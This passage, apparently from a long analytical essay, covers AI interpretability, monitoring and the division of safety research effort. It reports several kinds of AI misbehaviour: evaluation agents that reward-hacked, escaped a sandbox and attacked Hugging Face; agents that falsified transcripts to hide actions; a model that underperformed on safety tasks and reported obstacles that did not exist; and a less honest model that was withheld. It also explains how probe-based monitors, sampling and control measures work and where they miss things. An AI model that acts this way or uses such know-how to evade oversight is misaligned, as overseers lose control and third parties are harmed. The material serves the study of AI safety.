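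Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim of fully understanding models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared it to following a program's whole computation with a debugger instead of printing out a few values. He thinks full understanding is most valuable when a model's behaviour fits more than one explanation, as when it might be scheming. He also thinks the field is making progress. His team had trained small networks in which nearly all the weights were zero, and could trace how one performed a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a program with the right kind of quotation mark.

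Explaining how a network handles quotation marks is much simpler than finding a hidden aim, and Gao's networks take far more computation to train than ordinary ones of similar ability. Still, the pragmatic approach has a weakness that Gao's doesn't. It depends on tasks whose answers researchers can already check, while the worry about hidden aims concerns cases where nobody knows the answer. A method that does well on planted aims may not find natural ones, and someone who understood why the method works could better judge whether it would.

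Orgad and colleagues try to give both sides a common standard. They call interpretability research actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They grade such research on how precisely it describes the action and how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. A remark that some finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both. Their high-scoring examples include methods for editing particular facts in a model's weights, and Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a 2025 safety audit.

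The field doesn't yet fully meet this standard. Orgad and colleagues note that journals and conferences accept papers that present a new method with no application, and may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Many experiments use small models and test only their prediction of a single token. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough. The most capable models are also mostly closed, so outside researchers can't apply the methods to the systems that worry them most.

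The standard does not require every study to have an immediate use. Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work imperative, and some of the editing methods they praise grew out of earlier research that recommended no action. A funder who applied the standard to each paper might have stopped that research. It makes more sense to apply it to a line of work over several years, although this makes it much easier for researchers to excuse a lack of useful results.

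Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six research orientations, each with its own goals and trade-offs, and look for ways to combine evidence from internals with behavioural tests. They also discuss the danger that a partial or mistaken explanation will give developers false confidence. Pressure tests gave the Comet's designers similar false confidence.

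### Activation probes in live monitoring

Probes, which are simpler than sparse autoencoders, went into use while researchers were arguing about the latter. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind on probes that detect misuse, and calls them a practical, deployed part of safety systems. They take little compute and are fairly hard to fool, though Google DeepMind found that existing ways of getting round a model's safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time in tests on cyberattacks, whichever detection method it used. Both companies were trying to detect users who meant harm, and neither addressed the possibility that a model might itself learn to evade a probe.

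OpenAI uses probes to look for misbehaviour by its models. It expanded its monitoring in August 2026, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that activation classifiers inspected every token the models produced and passed possible problems to automated investigators. The whole system added an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models. Since a probe uses so little computation, the investigators probably account for most of this. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff couldn't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

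OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a four-layer system in which probes take the least compute. The designers set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepted false alarms, because a second model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code to examine the evidence. Diario TI's *OpenAI* adds that, for sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

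A probe's flags need a second check because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose it occurs in one agent session in 10,000, and a probe catches 95% of those sessions while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. In a million sessions, the probe would flag 95 of the 100 bad ones and about 20,000 good ones. That is too many to alert an engineer about each one, but a second model can read through them.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* says that frontier RL runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. It gives "the sensitivity of the probes" as the reason, which could mean that they miss too much or flag too much. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring requirement in August covered all RL training with tools for the stronger models. OpenAI may have changed the system since then. Either way,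 it now relies on another model to read the transcript for some of its riskiest work.

### What the alert times show

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. Business Today reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the point when the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene.

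That seems likely, but the replay was a fairly easy test. OpenAI built the new system after studying the incident, so it knew what the monitors had to catch. Diario TI notes that no independent party has published a check of the result. More importantly, OpenAI had not been running its misalignment monitors on the internal cyber evaluations where the incident began. A simpler monitor might also have flagged the incident if it had been running. The replay is therefore stronger evidence for monitoring more of what models do than for any particular method of monitoring.

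A case from September is better evidence, because the monitors were checking events that nobody had seen before. During a training run, a model used a mistake in the network's settings to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier RL training to strengthen containment.

Neither case shows that reading activations made the difference. OpenAI's alert times are for the whole system, and ordinary logs show unexpected internet connections. If training runs were already skipping the probes in September, the probes didn't contribute to that alert. *Rogue AI Agents: Is Surface-Level Monitoring Enough*, which favours reading activations, concedes that doing so wouldn't have resolved the Hugging Face incident. It also points out that businesses using a closed model usually can't see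 the activations and have to trust the developer to monitor them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

A developer can also monitor a model without any interpretability. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for safety straight after replying. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. The method has revealed large-scale misuse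 that other methods missed, and it should improve as the models do.

Self-assessment works best when the danger comes from the user, because a dangerous model that has learned to hide something may also hide it when assessing itself. The best reason to use a probe alongside self-assessment is that a probe doesn't depend on the model's honesty in the same way.

### How much understanding a probe needs

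A developer can build a probe with labelled examples and access to a model's activations, without a theory of what the activations mean. Similarly, a randomised trial can show that a drug works without explaining how. Google DeepMind's ordinary probes even did better than those built on supposedly meaningful features.

Probes may miss kinds of behaviour that nobody has labelled. OpenAI is still testing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. If the probes never flagged one kind of misbehaviour, it would have to occur 59 times before the sample had a 95% chance of including at least one case, and the reviewing model would still have to recognise it.

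That last step can fail. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's report that Astra was giving up on safety research too easily, by abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. The monitors did not flag this as misalignment, and in most sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly. Researchers noticed the pattern while using the model, then measured it by giving Astra matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was described as safety research, compared with about 16% when it wasn't. The comparison didn't establish why Astra behaved this way.

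Understanding also helps developers predict when a probe will stop working. A new model has new activations, so its developer has to retrain the probe, which is straightforward. The problem is harder when a model changes in response to the probe. If developers use RL to penalise whatever the probe flags, training may remove the signal the probe detects without removing the misbehaviour.

Whether a model can learn to cheat without setting off a probe should depend partly on what the probe detects. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and a signal that accompanies cheating is not enough to show that the model knows it is cheating, as the title claims it does. If the model needs the signal to cheat, it will have trouble avoiding the probe,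 but if the signal is a by-product, training could remove it without reducing the cheating. Researchers can begin to distinguish these cases by suppressing the signal and checking whether the model still cheats, which they can do long before they understand the rest of the network.

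## Failures before release and harm that cannot be undone

A developer that plans to learn from use assumes that nothing very bad will happen before release and that any harm afterwards will be small enough to undo. Critics doubt both assumptions, and since July 2026 they have had a real case to cite against the first.

METR set out that first doubt in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It compared the usual safety tests to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which come before sale because the customer is the person most at risk. A powerful model can endanger people other than its customers before its developer releases it. Someone could steal its weights, or an employee could misuse it. The model might also pursue an aim its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights elsewhere. METR thought this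 could happen even during training.

The argument counts against pre-deployment evaluation as well as learning from use, because a test just before release comes too late for all of these dangers. METR had done a lot of this testing itself and still thought it was probably necessary. But it wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and to avoid building models that their safeguards couldn't handle.

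METR also argued that training is much less reversible than release. A developer can end the risk from public or internal use by withdrawing the model. But once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if the developer never runs the model again. Deleting the weights helps only if nobody has already copied them.

METR's article gives no example of an unreleased model harming an outsider. Eighteen months later there was one.

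### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent (a model working by itself with software tools) has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block such work and let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

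According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some may have no solution. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198.

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the attackers' work,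 though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert notified OpenAI of strange activity inside its own systems, which the agents had also attacked, and its staff connected the two incidents the following day.

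OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the first message between agents to a training run on 12 May. By late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

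OpenAI and METR describe the motive differently. OpenAI says a primary driver was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents could already produce the flags, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. The attack gained them nothing because the scorer made no such check.

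OpenAI's account also mentions this mistaken belief, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Either way, the agents were reward hacking. But the emphasis matters when designing a remedy, because keeping the answers off the internet would not have stopped an agent that already had its answer and was concerned about how it would be marked.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were probably attacking a third party without permission, then carried on. One dropped its objection after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part.

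The investigation was only partly independent. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact what they published. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too long to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that, while drafting, it considered that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. Such investigators need companies to invite them, whereas the Farnborough engineers who tested the Comet didn't depend on de Havilland's goodwill for access to wreckage from any later crash.

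Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports Mackenzie Arnold's view that the OpenAI incident would seemingly not be reportable under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. California's law requires a company to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, but sets no minimum standard for managing them.

### Alignment, security and crash tests

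People who study AI safety have mostly treated the attack as a failure of alignment, because the agents could tell that they were exceeding their task and did it anyway. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A stronger agent may find a vulnerability that a weaker one missed, and may learn to keep its plans out of the reasoning that monitors read. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she personally saw the attack as a major warning shot, and that it might be the last.

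Security practitioners have mostly concluded that OpenAI neglected ordinary precautions, and much of the timeline supports them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises it as a series of signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Many of the agents shared one set of login credentials, and the monitors OpenAI used elsewhere weren't running on these tests. Stopping the run on 27 June required no theory of neural networks. But the agents also exploited previously unknown software flaws in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested, so routine precautions might only have delayed them.

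Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already “Solving” Alignment?*, is more optimistic. He asks readers to imagine testing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes, and concluding from the damage to the dummies that cars are inherently unsafe. He adds that new technologies nearly always bring risks, which usually become apparent quickly. He regards alignment as a process rather than an endpoint. On this view, a company is doing roughly what it should if it finds a serious fault in an unreleased model, explains it publicly and changes its methods.

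A result from OpenAI supports him. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and surrounding software that its products use, and their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by as much as a hundredfold. With a hundredfold drop, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven might not have succeeded, since the agents depended on one another's discoveries. But a single agent started the main message board, so a low rate is less reassuring when OpenAI runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

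More importantly, the crash-test analogy fails because the incident harmed a real company, Hugging Face, rather than a dummy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compares it to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't aboard. Hanania is right that the risk became apparent early, in May, but OpenAI didn't correct it until another company had been harmed.

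These readings are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Better security would have stopped this attack, but the agents' willingness to attack was still a fault in the models. It is still unclear how much a developer can rely on security as models improve. The July attack doesn't settle this, because OpenAI's security had such obvious gaps.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

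Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI would spread slowly enough for people to notice harms and respond, but events in the summer of 2026 challenged that argument. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, rather than when the public uses them. They also acknowledge that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how uneven AI progress could be, so the speed at which AI improved at hacking surprised them.

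They now place themselves between the two camps. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI failed to protect itself and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they don't think controlling agents is a solved problem. They want more research on it, tools that put existing research into practice, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They also want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. They think extra money will achieve more if spent on control, meaning methods that restrain a model whatever it is inclined to do, than on alignment.

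They still think AI progress is continuous, and they count the incidents as evidence for this view because the rogue agents came to public attention while still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

That is a reasonable reading of the known incidents, but an agent that hid its actions well would not be among them. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack only after an alert about something else, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. So the agents were trying to hide what they did, but they seem to have been bad at it, at least with OpenAI.

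Their preference for control also doesn't remove the need for scientific work to find out whether a monitor that catches this year's agents will catch next year's. Counting how many it catches this year won't answer that question.

### Weighing a lesson against a disaster

The Hugging Face attack supports the part of the objection about failures before release, but not the part about harm that cannot be undone, because Hugging Face recovered. Hypothetical numbers help show why irreversible losses change the decision.

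Suppose a developer could release a model to everyone tomorrow and expects to learn things worth 100 units, measured in money or anything else it values. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a hidden fault that would cause a disaster with 1,000,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 units, so the expected value of releasing the model is 100 − 1,000 = −900 units. The developer should hold it back, even though 999 out of 1,000 such releases would go well.

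Now suppose that the same damage builds up evenly over 200 weeks, and that withdrawing the model after the first week would stop it. The loss falls to 5,000 units and the expected loss to 5, so release is worth +95. The fault is as likely as before and would do as much damage if nobody acted, but the developer can now limit the damage by acting on what it learns in the first week.

Releasing a model in stages can have a similar effect when the damage would come all at once. The developer first gives the model to 1% of its users, then to everyone if it sees nothing wrong. The table covers 100 models with the hidden fault, under the simplifying assumption that the developer still learns its 100 units' worth.

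| Type of fault | Disaster in the first stage | Noticed and stopped | Missed, then disaster | Value of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger grows with the number of users, clear warnings | 1 | 95 | 4 | +50 |
| Danger grows with the number of users, faint warnings | 1 | 50 | 49 | −400 |
| A few users are enough, clear warnings | 50 | 48 | 2 | −420 |
| No warnings | 1 | 0 | 99 | −900 |

In the first row, five of the 100 faulty models end in disaster, so staging cuts the expected loss from 1,000 units to 50 and makes release worthwhile. In the last row, staging only postpones the disaster. With these numbers, the developer breaks even if ten of the 100 faulty models end in disaster.

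A model that can help someone make a pathogen belongs in the third row, because even a small first stage of release may include a person who would use it that way. A model that behaves well until it is capable enough to gain from misbehaving belongs in the last row. Most everyday faults in ChatGPT are much milder than anything in the table.

The sum leaves out the model's value to its users. If including it brought the total benefit to 2,000 units, immediate release would have a net value of 1,000 and be better than never releasing. A staged release with clear warnings would have a net value of 1,950, so it would still be better than immediate release unless the delay reduced that value by more than 950.

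The numbers are hard to get. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 releases without a disaster to show that the chance was below one in 1,000, and the models would all have to be alike. A good record also doesn't show which row the next model belongs in, because that depends on how the fault works. OpenAI already treats this kind of harm separately. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version of the framework reserves its closest tracking for severe risks that are "instantaneous or irremediable".

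METR's argument implies that the first stage begins earlier than the table shows. In July, OpenAI had not given its research model to any customers, but it was running a huge number of agents with reduced safeguards. Tests can also be done in stages. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them reason for longer, so it could have started with short runs and lengthened them only after checking the transcripts. A few dozen agents might not have revealed the problem, however, because much of it came from agents meeting one another.

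### Pauses, a withheld model and staged reviews

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability, whatever the company plans to do with it. At the lower "High" level, it requires safeguards for deployment. After July, OpenAI extended its precautions much further into training.

OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in RL training for its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. When work resumed, it moved safety and alignment research into the newly secured systems first and left many other jobs waiting.

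In the escape on 20 September, which OpenAI's monitors caught within 15 minutes, the model used its access to ask a public chatbot a question. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology site. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though it would have been little use on 27 June because nobody gave an order to stop.

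Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't one of the paused models. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission. Sam Altman called the decision normal practice, since the model would have been bad for users. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model again.

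This favours pre-deployment evaluation. OpenAI found the fault without exposing the public to it, and could hold the model back without knowing why it had become less honest. But if OpenAI retrains the model without knowing the cause, it may repeat the mistake or merely teach the model to pass the test.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes guidelines for RL training that OpenAI published on 29 September. Under the guidelines, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to break the test environment and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. They should also use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only training, not internal or external deployment.

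In November, OpenAI described a sequence in which a model starts in research, without live internet access, then moves to internal deployment and finally to external deployment. It needs a safety review before each move. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's alignment. As the model gains access to real systems, containment has to loosen and safety has to depend more on alignment. Evidence that the model stayed inside its sandbox is therefore least useful when the company lets it out.

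OpenAI reviews its own models, though its foundation's safety committee oversees the process. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will have access to some of OpenAI's models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The same week as the announcement, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

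A company that pauses also loses ground to its rivals. OpenAI made that complaint on 30 November, when it proposed that all developers be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross agreed capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Scaling laws forecast an equivalent measure, so a developer could estimate before training whether a model would cross a threshold.

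Perplexity measures how close a model is to a threshold, but not whether the safeguards at that threshold are good enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, and says the decision was unrelated to any incident.

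### What a safety case rests on

Such reviews can examine a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries, where companies have long used such arguments. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases for AI. It thought a mathematical guarantee was probably out of reach, but that a developer should be able to offer a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

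OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Breaking a safety case into its individual claims helps show why. A safety case for a training run like those of summer 2026 would need claims such as these.

| Claim | What observation can supply | What needs understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't get out of its sandbox | Strong models have tried and failed | How the network is built, and what a stronger model might find |
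| Monitors will notice if it tries | The share of staged or replayed attempts that they catch | Whether a real attempt would look like those |
| Staff will stop the run in time | Drills and measured delays | Very little |
| The model seldom tries | Its rate of misbehaviour in tests | Whether it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test |
| The argument also covers the next model | Nothing, until the model exists | Which behaviours the new training will change |

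The first row depends on understanding computers and networks, which people designed and can inspect, so OpenAI can improve that part of the argument a great deal without learning anything new about neural networks. The later rows depend on the model itself, and there is much less evidence for them.

Understanding models also matters when a developer combines separate failure rates into one estimate. Suppose a model tries to escape in one run out of 1,000, the sandbox fails in one attempt out of 100, and the monitors miss one escape in 20. If these failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed once in two million runs. But a model capable of finding a hole in the sandbox may also be capable of fooling the monitors. If every model that escaped could fool them, the figure would be one in 100,000. A developer who measured all three rates accurately but assumed they were independent could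 therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of 20.

After an incident, the developer also has to argue that it has fixed the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out, among other things, whether particular RL runs taught the model to misbehave and whether the planned remedies would address the root cause. OpenAI has part of an answer from searching its old training records. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model, and that some of these attempts had earned rewards.

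OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the attack. That caution is right, because the records show only that two things rose together. To test the explanation, OpenAI could repeat the training on a smaller model with and without the loopholes, as Golechha and colleagues did, and then give both versions some impossible tasks in a sealed sandbox. If both looked for a way out of the sandbox equally often, removing the loopholes would not have fixed the problem.

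## How effort is divided between the two

Repeating OpenAI's training with and without the loopholes would take staff time and computing power that could otherwise go to monitoring the next run. Developers make choices like this all the time, but they seldom publish how many people or chips go to each kind of work. Most of the evidence about the division comes from counting research papers, which leaves out companies' unpublished work.

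### What the paper counts measure

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A keyword search and a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A model then sorted these into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, post-deployment risks, ethics and bias, the safety of agents, interpretability, policy, and privacy and security.

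The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while post-deployment risks remained a low priority. Strauss and colleagues also report that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers.

The 4% is 67 papers out of 1,527 on generative AI of every kind, after adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked at the companies. Most of the 1,527 aren't about safety, so the figure doesn't mean that only 4% of the companies' safety research is about deployment. The team found the 67 by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "clinician", "phishing" and "sycophancy". A laboratory experiment on sycophancy would therefore count, but a study of a million real conversations wouldn't if its title and abstract used none of the words. Google DeepMind wrote nearly two-thirds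 of the company papers, so the result reflects its research more than that of the other four companies.

Only four papers in the database were about moderating or filtering model outputs, although developers rely heavily on both.

A newer count suggests an even larger imbalance. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 37.6% analysed the internals of models and 0.8% drew on evidence from deployed systems, a ratio of 47 to 1.

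Much of that gap depends on what counts as safety. Silva uses a narrow definition, which covers misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems, and classes discrimination, privacy and most other harm to people as ethics. Silva chose this definition to show that the one now dominant among AI developers leaves out harm to Black people. Among the 4,226 ethics papers, 4.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 2.2% analysed internals. Combining the safety and ethics papers lowers the ratio to about 4 to 1, which is still a large gap.

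Conference papers are also a poor guide to some kinds of safety work. Silva found only 18 papers on monitoring and two on control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that much recent safety research appears in preprints and blog posts instead. They added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their own collection of 3,555 papers, and placed each paper in up to three categories.

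Letting a paper belong to several categories helps when it fits both kinds of work. Strauss's team allowed only one category per paper, so it classified several papers on sycophancy as alignment, although users encounter the problem. A research team at Anthropic works closely with the staff who build the company's deployed safeguards, and expects quick feedback on whether its methods work. Its papers could reasonably be counted as either kind.

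The categories don't match the division between deployment and understanding very well. A paper on training a model to refuse more requests is pre-deployment work, but it may explain nothing about how the model works. A paper on model internals may lead to a probe that runs on live traffic.

Figures for staff and money are even rougher. Informal estimates from 2025 suggest that about 600 people work full-time on technical safety research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies have on the order of 5,000 researchers. People who count safety staff rely largely on team web pages and published work, so they probably miss many engineers who run monitors and investigate abuse.

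Bengio and colleagues report that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include making society more resilient to AI, while the UK AI Security Institute's grants for similar work total at most £4 million. Neither figure separates money for studying models from money for studying their use.

### What companies have reason to pay for

A company that sells access to a model will pay for a lot of deployment work whether or not it cares about safety. It needs to keep the service running and stop criminals from using it, and it wants to know why customers leave. Each new user also adds to the company's usage logs.

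AI companies have less commercial reason to study harms that users don't complain about. A bank will complain if a chatbot invents account balances, but a lonely teenager who has come to depend on a companion bot may keep using it. Strauss and colleagues mention lawsuits against Character.AI over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A company that studied such dependence might produce evidence that plaintiffs could use against it.

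They also complain that companies' reports concentrate on malicious users and neglect profitable uses that may do as much harm. This is to be expected, since a report about catching criminals makes a company look vigilant. OpenAI's frank account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update is an exception, though OpenAI published it only after users had noticed the problem.

Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harm. But in Silva's figures, control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together account for only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, so research on catastrophes can't be displacing much other work at these conferences. A simpler explanation is that researchers study what they can access, and anyone can download an open model.

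Frontier AI companies commonly defend their position by arguing that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic made this argument in its 2023 essay "Core Views on AI Safety", reasoning that some serious problems may appear only in very capable systems and that some safety methods work only on large ones. These models cost so much that a company building them also needs customers or very patient investors.

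The evidence since then partly supports this. Nobody could have learned from a small model that agents would escape OpenAI's sandbox and attack Hugging Face. Emergent misalignment appears in smaller open models, but at such different rates that they are a poor guide to larger ones. However, the argument shows only that safety researchers need access to frontier models, not that they have to work for a company that builds them. Critics add that each new company at the frontier gives the others a reason to hurry.

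Jan Leike helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had pledged in 2023 to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In reply to Leike, Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

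The usual defence, that products pay for the chips safety researchers use, is true, but products may not be the main competitor for those chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that will be safety research, but most of it probably goes to training and testing the next model. If OpenAI's spending was similar in 2024, Leike's team was competing for chips more with the development of the next model than with ChatGPT.

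Gan uses a mathematical model to work out who should give up compute if a regulator wants more of it to go to safety. Taking chips from customers reduces their service immediately, while taking chips from capability research hurts them later, because the research finishes later, which delays both better models and the release of the chips it was using.

Gan assumes a starting split of 50% of compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. On that split, taking chips for safety from customers sacrifices less than taking them from capability research only if customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute once the research is finished. If capability research starts with more than about 64%, taking chips from it sacrifices less, however much compute customers could use later. Gan thinks the laboratory with the 73% figure is in that position. The model treats safety research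 as a single activity, so it can't be used to decide whether the extra chips should run monitors or experiments.

When Safe Superintelligence was founded in June 2024, it said that having no product would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Its researchers do not have to compete with customers for chips. But the company also has no production traffic to learn from, and its investors will still expect a return eventually. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever has since come to put more weight on gradual release.

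### Who can do which work

Developers hold usage logs, incident reports, training data and the results of their own tests. Most outsiders have none of these, but they do have open models and public collections of chats such as WildChat.

With an open model, a university team can run almost any experiment on training or internals that it can afford. Golechha and colleagues used open models to recreate Anthropic's study of reward hacking. Studying use is much harder for outsiders, since even Deployment Simulation gives only a rough guide when run on public chats. This helps explain why so few papers draw on deployed systems.

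Even developers can't see every safeguard around their models, because when another business builds a product on a model, that business is responsible for many of the safeguards. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many businesses install such safeguards or how well the safeguards work.

Developers have the least reason to publish research on how their products harm people, but hardly anyone else can do this research.

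Bengio and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, which involves reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office. These reports will help somewhat by revealing kinds of failure that outsiders didn't know about. But a regulator who receives ten reports of the same failure can't tell how common it is without knowing how many conversations there were. Developers also can't report what they haven't noticed, and the legal definition of an incident may be too narrow, as it apparently was in three American states for the Hugging Face attack.

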